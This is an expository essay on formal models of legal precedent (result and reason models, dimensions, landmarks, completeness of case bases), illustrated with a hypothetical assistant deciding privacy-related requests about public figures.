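They also differ about what a court adds to the law when it follows a precedent. On Lamond's account, each new case extends a list of facts that are not enough to defeat the original reason. Horty and Bench-Capon object that a list of single facts ignores combinations. Suppose that after Precedent A, the assistant answers a hostile question about a senator's voting record because the senator is a public figure. It has now ranked {p1} above {d1} and {d3} separately. Then a hostile asker wants to know about the senator's divorce, so d1 and d3 are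 both present. Both facts are on Lamond's list, but the assistant has never ranked p1 above the two together, and they may well weigh more heavily against it in combination. Horty and Bench-Capon rank sets of facts instead, which leaves open whether p1 outweighs the pair. That seems the better treatment.

### Reasons that are too broad, or unclear

A short reason settles more situations, including some that the decision-maker never thought about. In Precedent A, newspapers had already covered the senator's divorce. But the assistant gave only the senator's fame as its reason, so A forces "help" even when someone asks about a senator's divorce that no newspaper has reported. Probably no one would want this, and the result model would have left the matter open. If the assistant had cited both fame and publication, A would settle only its original four situations.

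*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* describes the same choice for courts. A court that doubts whether one factor would have been enough on its own can include others in its reason, which constrains later courts less. A court that wants to give guidance has an incentive to include fewer factors.

Another way to block the unwelcome result is to count the *absence* of publication as a factor for declining. The unreported divorce then has an opposing factor that Precedent A lacked, so A no longer forces "help", and the number of settled situations drops from 16 to 12. Prakken proves that adding such factors never changes what the result model forces, because in that model the missing publication already distinguishes the case. It can change what the reason model forces, so an analyst using that model has to decide whether "unpublished" is a reason to decline or just the lack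 of a reason to help. Horty suggests deciding this separately for each factor, while Rissland and Ashley, in work that Prakken discusses, would count an absence against a side only if judges have said that it counts.

All of this assumes that the reader knows what the reason was. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* assumes that each case has exactly one clear reason, but acknowledges that real judges may offer several, agree on the result for different reasons, or give no general reason. Adam Rigoni has extended the model to decisions with more than one reason, but his extension doesn't help a reader who can't tell what the reasons were.

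Courts and scholars still debate which parts of a decision carry authority (Capps, *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, 2026). In most jurisdictions, according to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023), an earlier court's statement of law binds only if it was necessary for the outcome. But the meaning of "necessary" is contested. In recent years, the US Supreme Court has suggested that the binding part is the proposition that the outcome follows from the facts, or the main rationale, or any condition without which the outcome would have been different, among other candidates.

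These readings can give different answers in the formal models. Precedent A settles four situations if only the fact that its facts led to "help" is binding, as in the result model, and eight if the main rationale is binding. A later court that dislikes a precedent can exploit this uncertainty by reading omitted factors back into the reason. If courts could always do this, they could expand every reason to include all the winner's factors, and the reason model would constrain them no more than the result model does.

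### Reasons about amounts

So far every reason has been a set of factors, but many legal reasons concern amounts, such as "the taxpayer was abroad for at least a year". Horty (2019), in *Reasoning with dimensions and magnitudes*, extended both models to dimensions in the natural way and found that they coincide, so whatever reason a court states, its decision forces only what the result model would have forced.

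A tax example used by several of these theorists shows why. A court must decide whether someone who moved abroad has changed her fiscal domicile, the country where she is liable for income tax. A longer stay favors change, and so does earning a larger percentage of her income abroad. In the first case, the taxpayer stayed for 30 months and earned 60% abroad. The court ruled for change because a stay of at least 12 months is enough. The next taxpayer stayed for 24 months and earned 75% abroad. The precedent ought to force "change" here too, since her stay was twice as long as the first court said was enough and she earned a larger share of her income abroad.

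In Horty's first version, the first decision does not force the second court to find change. The second court can rule against change without contradicting the first, on the reason that the stay lasted *at most 24 months*. The first taxpayer stayed for 30 months, so the first court never weighed this reason or ranked its own above it.

Whenever a new case is weaker than a precedent on some dimension, the court can decide for the other side by citing the new case's own value on that dimension as a reason. When several precedents point the same way, the court can combine one such reason for each, and none of the precedents will satisfy the combination. The court is bound only when the new case is at least as strong on every dimension as one of the precedents, which is exactly when the result model forces the outcome.

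The court cannot do this with factors, because the absence of a factor for one side is not automatically a reason for the other, whereas a value on a dimension that is weaker for one side is always stronger for the other. If every factor's absence did count for the other side, the two models would coincide for factors as well.

Horty's paper proposes two repairs. One requires a court to base its decision on different dimensions from those used by any opposing precedent whose rule applies to the new case. The first tax court relied on the length of the stay, so the second can't cite the length of the stay against it. The only other reason it could give is that the taxpayer earned at most 75% abroad. But that was also true of the first taxpayer, who earned 60%, and the first court ruled for change, so under this repair the precedent forces the second court to do the same.

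The other repair restricts courts to acceptable reasons, for instance those that use salient values. If one year and three years were the only salient lengths of stay, the second court could not cite "at most 24 months". It would have to cite "at most three years", which the first taxpayer's 30 months also satisfied. Horty proves that for factor-based cases translated into dimensions, either repair restores the constraints of the original reason model, given a suitable choice of acceptable reasons. He revised the model again in *Modifying the reason model*, and Prakken confirms that this version doesn't collapse into the result model.

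Rigoni's repair, in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent* (2018), fixes in advance which side each value favors. Each dimension has a switching point, a value or range of values that separates those favoring one side from those favoring the other. In Prakken's reconstruction, stays of 18 months or more might favor change, stays of 6 months or less might favor no change, and anything between might favor neither. A court then can't use a stay of 24 months as a reason against change. The amounts can again be treated like factors, and the ranking works much as it did before.

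Prakken worries that nobody may know where the switching points are. Whether earning 60% of one's income abroad favors a change of domicile probably depends on the rest of the case. It is much easier to agree that 70% favors change more than 60% does, so his own model uses only the direction of each dimension. A precedent forces its outcome when the new case is at least as favorable to that outcome as the stated value on every dimension the reason mentions. The second taxpayer meets this condition easily, with 24 months against a stated 12.

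This is simple to apply, but it can make reasons rigid. Suppose a third taxpayer stayed for 24 months and earned only 50% abroad. She has a weaker case for change than the first taxpayer on both dimensions, yet the precedent still forces "change". Her low foreign income can't count as an exception because income wasn't part of the first court's reason. Prakken considers letting unmentioned dimensions distinguish a case when they are less favorable than in the precedent. But then the court might as well have stated the precedent's actual value on each of them, and there is no advantage in leaving dimensions out. If any value on an unmentioned dimension could distinguish a case, then even a higher foreign income would let a court depart from the precedent, which is absurd. Prakken suggests marking particular values as favoring a side where this is known, but leaves the details to later work.

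Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2023), in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, think that all these repairs are unnecessary. Whether a fact, such as a stay of 24 months, gives a reason for change is a legal judgment, and they would have courts make such judgments before comparing precedents. Since the length of stay and the percentage of income trade off against each other, the relevant factor combines them as "sufficient percentage given the absence". Once a court has decided whether that factor is present, the original reason model applies and the collapse does not arise.

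This keeps the ranking of reasons simple but moves much of the difficulty to an earlier stage. To decide whether the percentage was sufficient, a court still has to compare the new taxpayer with earlier ones on both months and income. Earlier decisions clearly place some combinations of the two on one side or the other. No precedent settles the combinations in between, so the parties have to argue about which factor applies.

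## Forced, permitted and undecided

When stated reasons count, the assistant's two precedents force "help" in 8 of the 64 fact situations and "decline" in another 8. In the remaining 48 they force neither outcome, so these situations are *undecided*. Under any consistent case base, each fact situation falls into one of these three groups, although some groups may be empty.

An outcome is *permitted* when a consistent case base does not force the opposite outcome. "Help" is therefore permitted in 56 situations: the 48 undecided ones and the 8 in which it is forced. In everyday use, "permitted" usually implies that the alternative is allowed too, but here a permitted outcome can be the only one available. The assistant has a choice only when both outcomes are permitted, meaning the situation is undecided.

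An undecided situation isn't always a close call. In 6 of the 48 undecided situations, all the factors present favor the same side. For example, suppose a journalist asks for published information about someone who is not a public figure, and none of the factors for declining is present. Precedent A doesn't force "help" here, because the assistant's reason for helping in A was that the person was a public figure. Declining would be strange, but it wouldn't contradict anything the assistant has decided. A does force "help" for a question about a senator's unreported divorce, even though many people would find that case hard.

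Lawyers use the phrase "case of first impression" for a case that no precedent governs. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* notes that they sometimes extend it to cases where several precedents apply and none clearly prevails, or where new factors appear. A formal model can't describe a case with a new factor until someone adds that factor to its list of factors.

### Permission with and without a precedent behind it

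Suppose one tenant's lease doesn't mention dogs, while a neighbor's lease explicitly allows one. Neither tenant breaches their lease by getting a dog, but if somebody complains, only the neighbor can point to a clause that permits it.

The formal models call an outcome "permitted" when no precedent rules it out, as with the silent lease. *Precedent as Permission* (Re 2021) bases its account of precedent on the other sense, in which a past decision positively authorizes later courts to do the same. Re distinguishes a precedent's permissive aspect, which supports the lawfulness of following it, from its prohibitory aspect, which counts against doing anything else. The two usually go together, since a court that must follow a precedent is also allowed to. But a precedent can have the permissive aspect alone, and in Re's "permission model" a court may always follow a precedent and never has to.

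Re thinks that precedents nobody has to follow would still affect what judges do. A judge who knows that following a precedent is lawful can do so instead of working out the right answer from scratch. She can also resist political allies who want a bolder ruling by saying that she is following precedent, whoever is right. In 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts of the US Supreme Court applied an abortion precedent from which he had dissented. Re asks whether the precedent constrained him or enabled him to moderate the Court at a time of intense political scrutiny, and his vote fits either explanation.

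The two senses of "permitted" differ in what a judge must justify. As Re puts it, "Giving permission, after all, is very different from pleading ignorance." A judge with a granted permission has to show only that she is following the precedent, though if she departs from it she must satisfy herself that the rest of the law supports her. When no precedent either forbids or authorizes a decision, she has to justify it on other grounds, and Re would have her rely on her own view of what the law requires.

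We can apply this to the assistant by treating a precedent as applicable wherever it forces an outcome under the reason model. Precedent A then authorizes helping in 8 situations, and Precedent B authorizes declining in 8 others. In the 48 undecided situations, the assistant's precedents allow it to help or decline, but it can't justify either choice just by citing a precedent.

If precedents *only* gave permission, however, the assistant's two decisions would settle none of the 64 situations. If it were asked again about the senator's divorce, it could help and cite A, or decline if it had good enough grounds of another kind. Re expects judges to converge anyway, because following precedent is convenient, but the formal models don't make predictions about behavior.

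Re also describes a mixture of permission and obligation. The Supreme Court generally requires a "special justification" before it overrules one of its own precedents. Once the Court finds one, the precedent could stop mattering, so that the justices have to apply their own view of the law. Or the justices could be permitted, but no longer obliged, to follow the precedent. Re favors this second arrangement because it would still let a justice lawfully keep the precedent despite a powerful argument that it was wrong.

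### When a case base forces both outcomes

A pure permission model can accommodate conflicting precedents, since one can authorize helping and another declining. Conflicts are a problem when precedents are binding. The usual definition allows only decisions that keep the case base consistent, so a case base that is already inconsistent would allow no decision.

*Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* (Canavotto, 2022) develops a solution that Horty had sketched. A court may decide a case for a given reason if doing so adds no new contradiction to the case base. An outcome is permitted if at least one allowable reason supports it, and obligatory if every allowable reason does. Canavotto proves that some reason is always allowable, so a court never has to decide the same case both ways.

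Suppose the assistant had also once declined to discuss an actor's unreported marriage because the information concerned family life. For a question about a senator's unreported divorce, Precedent A now forces "help" and the new precedent forces "decline". On Canavotto's definitions, both outcomes are permitted and neither is obligatory, because either decision only repeats a contradiction already on record. Unlike in an undecided situation, the assistant can't avoid contradicting a precedent. Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that contradicts fewer precedents, provided at least as many support it. Here each decision has one precedent for it and one against, so this suggestion doesn't favor either.

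### Missing facts and missing precedents

The assistant may also hesitate because it doesn't know enough about the request. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, show how to distinguish this from a gap in the precedents. They list the values each unknown feature could have and consider every combination. The case is *stable* if the result is always the same, either because the precedents force the same outcome every time or because they never force any outcome.

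For the assistant, suppose that the only unknown is whether the asker is hostile. The authors use the result model, but the idea works just as well when stated reasons count:

| Request | If the asker isn't hostile | If the asker is hostile | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's divorce, already reported | "help" forced | undecided | no |
| An actor's unpublished home address | "decline" forced | "decline" forced | yes |
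| The address of a senator and her children, already published | undecided | undecided | yes |

The assistant should find out more about the person asking about the divorce, because what it learns could settle the matter. It can decline to give the actor's address without finding out more. Learning whether the person asking for the senator's family address is hostile can't help, because no precedent settles that request either way.

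The cautious method described earlier resolves every unknown fact against the outcome in question, so it identifies the outcomes that are forced whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. When it finds none, it doesn't show whether that is because facts are unknown or because the precedents don't settle the case.

A national police force uses a simplified version of the stability method to help analysts identify fraudulent web shops. In one of the paper's examples, a shop has no trustmark and has drawn six complaints. The analyst doesn't know whether it has a terms and conditions page, or whether it displays a payment option that doesn't work. In an earlier case, an analyst ruled against a shop with no trustmark, a fake payment option and only two complaints, even though it had a terms page. If the new shop's payment option is fake, that precedent forces the same result whether or not it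 has a terms page. If the payment option is genuine, no precedent forces a result. The analyst should therefore try to pay, and doesn't need to look for the terms page.

Checking every combination of missing values could take a long time. Six unknown dimensions with six possible values each give 46,656 combinations. But if each dimension has a single most favorable and a single least favorable value for each side, Odekerken and colleagues need to check only two combinations, the best one for each outcome, because all the others lie between them. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* extends this approach to precedents whose own facts are uncertain.

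### Using a permission changes the law

If a shop is still undecided after investigation, the analyst may rule either way. Odekerken and colleagues consider these rulings especially worth recording because they can settle other undecided shops.

The assistant's undecided requests work in the same way. Take the polite request for the published address of a senator and her children, which involves p1, p2, d1 and d2. Precedent A doesn't force "help", because answering would reveal where someone lives, and Precedent B doesn't force "decline", because the address is already published. The assistant may choose either outcome, but its earlier rankings rule out fame as the only reason for helping and family life as the only reason for declining. Four decisions remain:

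| Outcome | Reason | Newly settled situations | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | p1 and p2 | 4 | 20 |
| help | p2 | 12 | 28 |
| decline | d2 | 8 | 24 |
| decline | d1 and d2 | 4 | 20 |

If the assistant helps because the senator is famous and the address is published, the new precedent covers every request with p1 and p2 but without d3. There are 8 of these, and A already settled 4, so the number of settled requests rises from 16 to 20. If the assistant declines because the answer would reveal where someone lives, the new precedent covers all 16 requests with d2 but without p3. B already settled 8 of those, so the number rises from 16 to 24.

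The choice also affects later requests from other people. Suppose a polite stranger asks for the published address of a senator who lives alone. The assistant must help if it helped in the earlier case, and must decline if it declined that case because of d2. Before the earlier decision it could have done either, so the order in which requests arrive can determine how some of them are decided. The decision to help also forces "help" for a journalist who wants the same address, but the decision to decline leaves her request undecided because of her journalistic purpose.

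A court can change the law even when it follows a precedent. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* makes this point and credits it to Lamond. In the earlier example of the hostile question about a senator's voting record, the assistant applies the rule from A unchanged, but it also adds a ranking of fame above hostility, which settles 4 more situations.

In the reason model, a decision can add constraint even when its outcome was already forced. If someone asks again about the senator's reported divorce, the assistant has to help. Giving fame as its reason again would change nothing. But if it says it is helping because the information is published, it ranks p2 above d1, and must then also help in 4 more situations, where polite askers want published family news about people who aren't famous. This can't happen in the result model, because it ignores reasons, and any case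 at least as strong as the new one is also at least as strong as the old one.

### Does an undecided case have a right answer?

The assistant's precedents permit either answer to the request for the senator's family address. Legal philosophers disagree about whether such a case still has one legally correct answer.

The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that the law sometimes leaves a case undecided. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that legal rules, whether they come from statutes or precedents, have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to ordinary cases and uncertainly at the margins. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars, but it may be unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule couldn't foresee every combination of facts, and they hadn't decided how much peace in the park they would give up for children's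 fun. A judge who faces the toy car has to make that choice, and in doing so she makes a little new law. Hart called this discretion, but he thought that judges shouldn't exercise it arbitrarily and that most cases were clear.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that judges still have law to apply when the rules run out, because the law also includes principles, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that a judge should look for the principles that best fit and justify the past decisions taken together, then apply them to the new case.

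One of Dworkin's main examples is *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a woman who suffered psychiatric harm after a road accident killed one of her children and injured the rest of her family. Earlier claimants had won damages when they saw an accident or reached the scene straight afterwards. McLoughlin heard the news at home and first saw her family in the hospital. A judge following Dworkin's method might consider the principle that careless drivers owe compensation only for physical injuries, but it doesn't fit the earlier awards. The principle that drivers must pay for emotional harm suffered at the scene, but not elsewhere, fits better, but it is hard to see why the place should matter. A principle based on what harm a driver could reasonably foresee also fits, and has a more convincing justification. Dworkin thought that this kind of reasoning nearly always leads to one right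 answer, even if competent judges disagree about what it is.

He also thought Hart's view was unfair to the losing party, who may have to pay for breaching a duty that the judge has only just created. Hart answered, in a postscript published after his death, that this objection has little force in hard cases, because the loser had no settled law to rely on. He accepted that judges use principles and analogies to fill the gaps, but thought these often support different outcomes, so the judge must still choose.

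Other critics asked why there should be a single best justification. One set of principles may fit the past decisions slightly better while another is morally more attractive, and there may be no common measure for comparing these advantages. Dworkin replied that real ties should be rare in a mature legal system, because a justification has so many decisions to explain. He added that uncertainty about which answer is right doesn't show that there isn't one. The claim that no answer is right is also a claim about the law, and it needs its own argument.

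His point about ties is much less convincing for the assistant, which has only two precedents. They fit equally well with the principle that the assistant should never reveal where anyone lives and the principle that it may repeat anything already published. These principles give opposite answers about the senator's family address. If one answer is right, it must be because one principle is morally better, and the precedents give almost no help in deciding which.

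Even judges on the same court differ about how often the law leaves a question open. In a 2019 opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Supreme Court may keep a precedent it considers wrong only if the earlier decision adopted a permissible reading of the legal text. Re observes that Thomas seems to think the law usually allows only one such reading, though one might expect almost every seriously disputed case to have more than one.

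The formal models don't settle the dispute between Hart and Dworkin. A situation is undecided when a particular set of precedents forces neither outcome. Both Hart and Dworkin could agree that a situation is undecided in this sense. Hart could add that the judge must now make law, and Dworkin that she must look for the best justification of the law as a whole. Horty and Bench-Capon describe their account of precedent as positivist, meaning roughly that past decisions bind because courts made them, whatever their moral merits. But they say in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* that this doesn't commit them to positivism about law in general.

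Whether a situation is undecided also depends on which inferences a model allows. Suppose the assistant had once given out a private person's address because it was already published, ranking p2 above d2. It ranked d2 above p1 in Precedent B, and p1 above d1 in Precedent A. Chaining these three rankings would imply that publication outweighs family privacy, so the assistant should answer a question about a private person's family that the newspapers have covered. The reason model doesn't chain rankings, so it leaves this request undecided. Some earlier models do allow chaining, one of them only between factors that promote the same value. Chaining settles more situations but makes contradictions more likely, because several decisions can rank reasons in a circle even though no two of them conflict.

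In the models, a *forced* outcome binds a court that can't overrule the precedent, even if the court thinks the earlier ranking of reasons was a mistake. Dworkin's ideal judge could reject such an outcome, because a few past decisions may count as errors under the best justification of them all.

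## How many cases it takes to settle everything

The assistant's two precedents leave 48 of the 64 fact situations undecided. Each further decision would settle some of them, and enough would settle all 64. Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case base *complete* when it forces an outcome for every fact situation. If it is also consistent, it forces exactly one outcome for each.

A single decision can make a case base complete if the case base doesn't have to be consistent. Suppose the assistant once declined to give a journalist published information about a public figure, although no factor for declining was present. The reasons for declining are at least as strong in every other request, so this decision would force "decline" in all 64 situations. The case base would be complete, but it would contradict Precedent A.

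Van Woerkom and colleagues examined a set of data on Dutch tort law that contained all 1,024 combinations of ten factors. It was therefore complete from the start, but 1.4% of its cases were inconsistent. Breaking a statute can help to show that an act was wrongful, yet the claim fails if the statute wasn't meant to prevent that kind of damage. The useful question is how many precedents a case base needs to be both complete and consistent.

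### Landmarks

A *landmark* is a precedent whose outcome the rest of the case base does not force. Precedents A and B are landmarks. If the assistant now helps a reporter who asks about the senator's reported divorce, that decision is not a landmark, because A already forces it.

Under the result model, the landmarks alone determine every outcome that a case base forces, provided exact duplicates are removed first. Duplicates would force each other, so neither would count as a landmark. If a precedent forces "help" for a request but isn't a landmark, then another precedent forces "help" for the first one's facts, and therefore also for the request, which is stronger still. We can keep replacing each precedent with a weaker one until we reach a landmark, which must happen eventually because a case base is finite. We can therefore delete all the other precedents without changing any forced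 outcome.

Under the reason model, one has to trim the precedents first and then look for landmarks among the trimmed versions.

Landmarks are also the place to look for mistakes. The reoffending data had 88 landmarks among 5,873 records. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offenses who did not reoffend. His record forced "does not reoffend" for 4,036 people, including 1,765 who did reoffend.

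### Two scales without an end

No finite case base is complete if one scale can always go further toward one outcome and another can always go further toward the opposite outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove this for age and prior offenses, where greater age points toward low risk and more prior offenses point toward high risk.

Any case base that contains both labels leaves some possible case undecided. For example, a woman could be one year older than the oldest person labeled "high-risk" and have one more prior offense than anyone labeled "low-risk". No precedent forces "high-risk" for her, because she is older than everyone in the high-risk precedents, and none forces "low-risk", because she has more prior offenses than everyone in the low-risk ones.

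Suppose the high-risk precedents concern people aged 30, 35 and 40, and the low-risk precedents concern people with 1, 4 and 5 prior offenses. A 41-year-old with 6 prior offenses is undecided. Labeling her high-risk settles her case, but a 42-year-old with 6 prior offenses is still undecided.

Because human lifespans are limited, the researchers capped the age scale by giving everyone aged 100 or more the single value "100+". Once a high-risk precedent has that value, nobody can count as older than the person in it, and the proof no longer works. Capping one dimension makes completeness possible but doesn't guarantee it. If a rule treated everyone over 60 as low-risk whatever their record, no finite set of precedents could cover every possible number of prior offenses.

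A program called CORELS had found the simple risk rule from earlier, so the researchers call the records they relabeled with it the CORELS data. The set contains 907 cases but only 6 landmarks. With age capped and one case added, it becomes complete while staying consistent, and 5 landmarks do all the work:

| Age | Prior offenses | Label | Whom this settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | high risk | everyone aged 20 or under |
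| 21 | 1 | low risk | everyone aged 21 or over with at most 1 |
| 23 | 2 | high risk | everyone aged 23 or under with at least 2 |
| 24 | 3 | low risk | everyone aged 24 or over with at most 3 |
| 100+ | 4 | high risk | everyone with at least 4 |

The last row is the added case. It replaces two landmarks in the original data, a 68-year-old with 4 prior offenses and a 75-year-old with 5. Those landmarks left the outcome for an 80-year-old with 4 undecided. The added case settles that outcome and makes both old landmarks redundant.

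### The precedents a rule needs

All five landmarks lie right at the edge where the rule changes from one label to the other. The same holds for factors. Suppose the assistant follows a monotone rule, meaning one that never switches away from an outcome when a request becomes stronger for it. To settle everything in line with that rule, it needs precedents of two kinds:

- The *weakest helped* requests, where removing any factor for helping, or adding any factor for declining, would change the outcome to "decline".
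- The *strongest declined* requests, where adding any factor for helping, or removing any factor for declining, would change the outcome to "help".

The weakest helped requests and the strongest declined requests are enough to settle every case. If we start with any request that gets help and weaken it one factor at a time for as long as the outcome stays "help", we end at a weakest helped request. That precedent forces "help" for the request we started with. The same argument in the other direction covers every request the assistant declines. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) gives this proof in a form that covers ordered values as well as factors.

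The assistant can't leave any of them out, either. If a weakest helped request is missing, only a weaker helped request could force "help" for it, and there is none. Kurz (2014) proves the point in *Competitive learning of monotone Boolean functions* by changing only the missing request's outcome, which gives another monotone rule that fits all the other decisions just as well.

So the number of precedents needed depends on the rule, and it varies a lot. There are 7,828,354 monotone rules over six factors. Here are four of them:

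| Rule | Weakest helped | Strongest declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Help exactly when the person is a public figure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Go down a list of priorities | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Help when more factors favor helping than declining | 15 | 20 | 35 |

If fame decides everything, two precedents are enough to settle every situation. In one, the assistant helps although fame is the only factor for helping and all three factors for declining are present. In the other, it declines although every factor for helping except fame is present and no factor for declining is. Each precedent settles 32 situations.

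The first condition that holds in the priority list decides the case: decline if the answer reveals where the person lives, help if the person is a public figure, decline if the asker is hostile, help if the information is already published, and decline if it concerns family life. If none of these holds, help only if the asker states a journalistic purpose.

To settle the first item, the assistant declines to give a polite journalist a senator's published address. Every other factor favored helping, so this decision forces "decline" in all 32 situations where the answer reveals where someone lives. Next, the assistant answers a hostile stranger's question about a senator's unreported family affairs, which settles 16 more. The other five precedents settle 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Mathematicians call rules of this kind nested. According to *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*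 (2017), a nested rule over n factors needs exactly n + 1 precedents.

A simple rule can take many precedents to settle. The rule in the last row only counts factors, but it needs 35 precedents, more than half of all the fact situations. These are the 15 weakest helped requests, in which the factors for helping outnumber those against by one, and the 20 strongest declined requests, which are ties. The number is high because a fortiori reasoning can't carry a result over from one factor to another. If the assistant helps because fame outweighs hostility, that doesn't settle whether publication outweighs hostility, even though the rule treats all factors alike.

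The reason model doesn't reduce these totals, because trimmed precedents work like ordinary ones in the result model. But it does make the necessary precedents easier to get. In the result model, the assistant has to wait for the hostile question about the senator's unreported family affairs, while in the reason model the same question about *reported* family affairs is enough if the assistant gives fame as its only reason.

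### The worst case

No monotone rule over six factors needs more than 35 precedents. For any even number of factors n, the maximum is

C(n, n/2) + C(n, n/2 + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. (If n is odd, round n/2 down.)

A request scores one point for each factor for helping that is present and one point for each factor for declining that is absent. With n factors, C(n, k) requests have k points, and this number is largest when k is at or next to n/2. With six factors, requests with at least 4 points get help under the counting rule. The rule's landmarks are all 15 requests with 4 points and all 20 with 3.

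No rule needs more cases than this. No weakest helped request is stronger than another, and no strongest declined request is stronger than another, so any sequence of requests in increasing order of strength contains at most two of these landmarks. A theorem of Paul Erdős implies that a set with this property can't be larger than the two biggest groups combined.

For CATO's 26 factors, the two biggest groups contain 10,400,600 and 9,657,700 situations. The most precedents a rule can need is therefore 20,058,300, about 30% of all possible fact situations. Kurz reports that when the number of factors is large, almost every monotone rule has a number of strongest declined cases equal to at least about half the size of the larger group. If that already holds at 26 factors, a typical rule needs at least about five million precedents for its strongest declined cases alone.

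The number of precedents needed to settle every case depends far more on the number of features than on how many values each feature can take. Gronau's *Recognition of monotone functions* extends the formula to features with many values, again by adding up the two largest groups. If age runs from 18 to 100+ and prior offenses from 0 to 20+, there are 1,743 combinations, but no monotone rule needs more than 42 precedents.

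### Finding a rule one does not know

The formula for the worst case comes from research on monotone Boolean functions, which are monotone rules over strings of zeros and ones. Mathematicians in that field asked the harder question of how many cases someone who doesn't know the rule must put to someone who does. Gerbner, Imolay and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of a monotone Boolean function with k "reasons"*, credit Korobkov with proving that the worst case takes at least as many questions as the formula gives. Georges Hansel published a method in 1966 that never takes more. So in the worst case, someone who doesn't know the rule needs no more cases than someone who does.

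Hansel's method can ask many more questions than an easier rule needs. Kurz points out that even if the answer is always "yes", the method still asks at least C(n, n/2) questions for n factors. With six factors that is 20, where a single precedent would have been enough. A later method by Gainanov finds the landmarks (the weakest helped and strongest declined requests) one by one. Roughly, it takes a request that gets help, weakens it factor by factor until any further weakening would get it declined, and then looks for a request that the landmarks found so far don't settle. With u weakest helped and l strongest declined requests, it takes at most n·u + 1 + l questions. For the priority list, that is 6·3 + 1 + 4 = 23.

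Knowing in advance that the rule is simple also reduces the number of questions needed. Gerbner and colleagues studied rules with a known number of weakest "yes" cases. With 26 factors, finding one such case takes 26 questions, and finding two takes 52.

All these methods choose each question in light of the earlier answers. Someone who chooses all the cases in advance, in one batch, must include every fact situation to be sure of identifying the rule, even if they know it is monotone. For any fact situation, there are two monotone rules that differ only there, so if the batch omits it, the examples could fit both rules.

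Even well-chosen questions can be too many or too difficult for a person to answer. In *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, Ersek Uyanık (2023) built question sequences, including one based on Hansel's method, to find out which combinations of criteria a decision-maker considers sufficient. She names the number and difficulty of the questions as the main obstacle to using these sequences in practice.

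### When the rule is known

If somebody can state the rule, a computer can find the missing precedents. Van Woerkom and colleagues did this for the welfare claims, using the version without sex, patient type and distance. They wrote the case base as logical formulas and gave it to Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that there are none. The procedure has three steps:

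1. Z3 looks for a fact situation that the case base leaves undecided.
2. The known eligibility rule labels it.
3. The labeled case joins the case base, and the search starts again.

The procedure stops when Z3 proves that no case is undecided. Without an age cap, it would run forever on the risk data, because there is always an older person with more prior offenses.

The 96,348 claims were already consistent, and after this procedure they were also complete, with 19 landmarks. That number follows from the rule, which requires a claimant to be at least 60, have paid contributions in at least four of five years, be the patient's spouse, live in the country, and have no more than £3,000. The weakest successful claimants are exactly 60 and have exactly £3,000 and four years of contributions. There are 5 of these, one for each year that can be missing. The strongest unsuccessful claimants fail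 a single condition as narrowly as possible and are as strong as possible on the rest. Ten of them fail on contributions, one for each way to have paid in only three years, and one fails on each of the other four conditions, which gives a total of 5 + 10 + 4 = 19.

If ages are whole years up to 100 and savings are whole pounds up to £10,000, these 19 cases settle about 129 million fact situations. The 96,348 randomly generated claims had missed at least one of the 19 cases, because a random claimant is very unlikely to be exactly 59 with no savings and a perfect record in every other respect.

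Both results are encouraging, but a simple rule produced every label in each set. The risk rule has three conditions and the welfare rule has five. Earlier cases settled much less in a set of 7,010 customers of a fictional phone company, where the outcome was whether the customer left. Under one method of choosing which way each feature points, 6,009 of the customers were landmarks, meaning that they set a new precedent.

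The second step of the completion procedure also relies on the rule. A solver can find undecided cases without knowing any rule, but somebody then has to decide them.

### New factors reopen old questions

So far the list of factors has stayed fixed, but in practice it grows as people decide more cases. HYPO's dimensions yielded 14 factors, and CATO's larger collection of cases added 12 more. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, expect this to happen in general, because each case involves only a few of the relevant features and new cases introduce others.

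A precedent settles a fraction 2^−(a + n − b) of the fact situations, where n counts the factors against the winner. If analysts recognize a new factor for the losing side that the old case lacked, n rises by one and the fraction halves. A new factor for the winning side leaves the fraction unchanged, because the precedent applies whether or not that factor is present.

Suppose the assistant has made the seven decisions that settle the priority list. They force "help" in 21 situations and "decline" in 43. Someone then points out that the list of factors leaves out the person being a child, which should count toward declining. Adding this factor doubles the number of fact situations to 128. The precedents for declining apply whether or not the person is a child, so they force "decline" in 86. The precedents for helping apply only when the person isn't a child, so they still force "help" in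 21. The remaining 21 situations are undecided, so the case base is no longer complete.

The number of new decisions needed to repair this depends on how the assistant weighs the new factor. If it would never give out information about a child, it only has to decline one request where everything else favors helping. If a person's age makes no difference, it has to decide three cases, one to replace each of the three weakest requests it helped with. In the worst case, each new factor roughly doubles the number of precedents needed. The maximum is 6,435 for HYPO's 14 factors and about 20 million for CATO's 26.

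### One issue at a time

Lawyers usually divide a dispute into issues and look for precedents on each one, rather than comparing whole cases. In US trade-secret law, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. To be a trade secret, the information must be valuable and the plaintiff must have kept it secret. These requirements are fixed, so courts need precedents only to decide whether each one is met.

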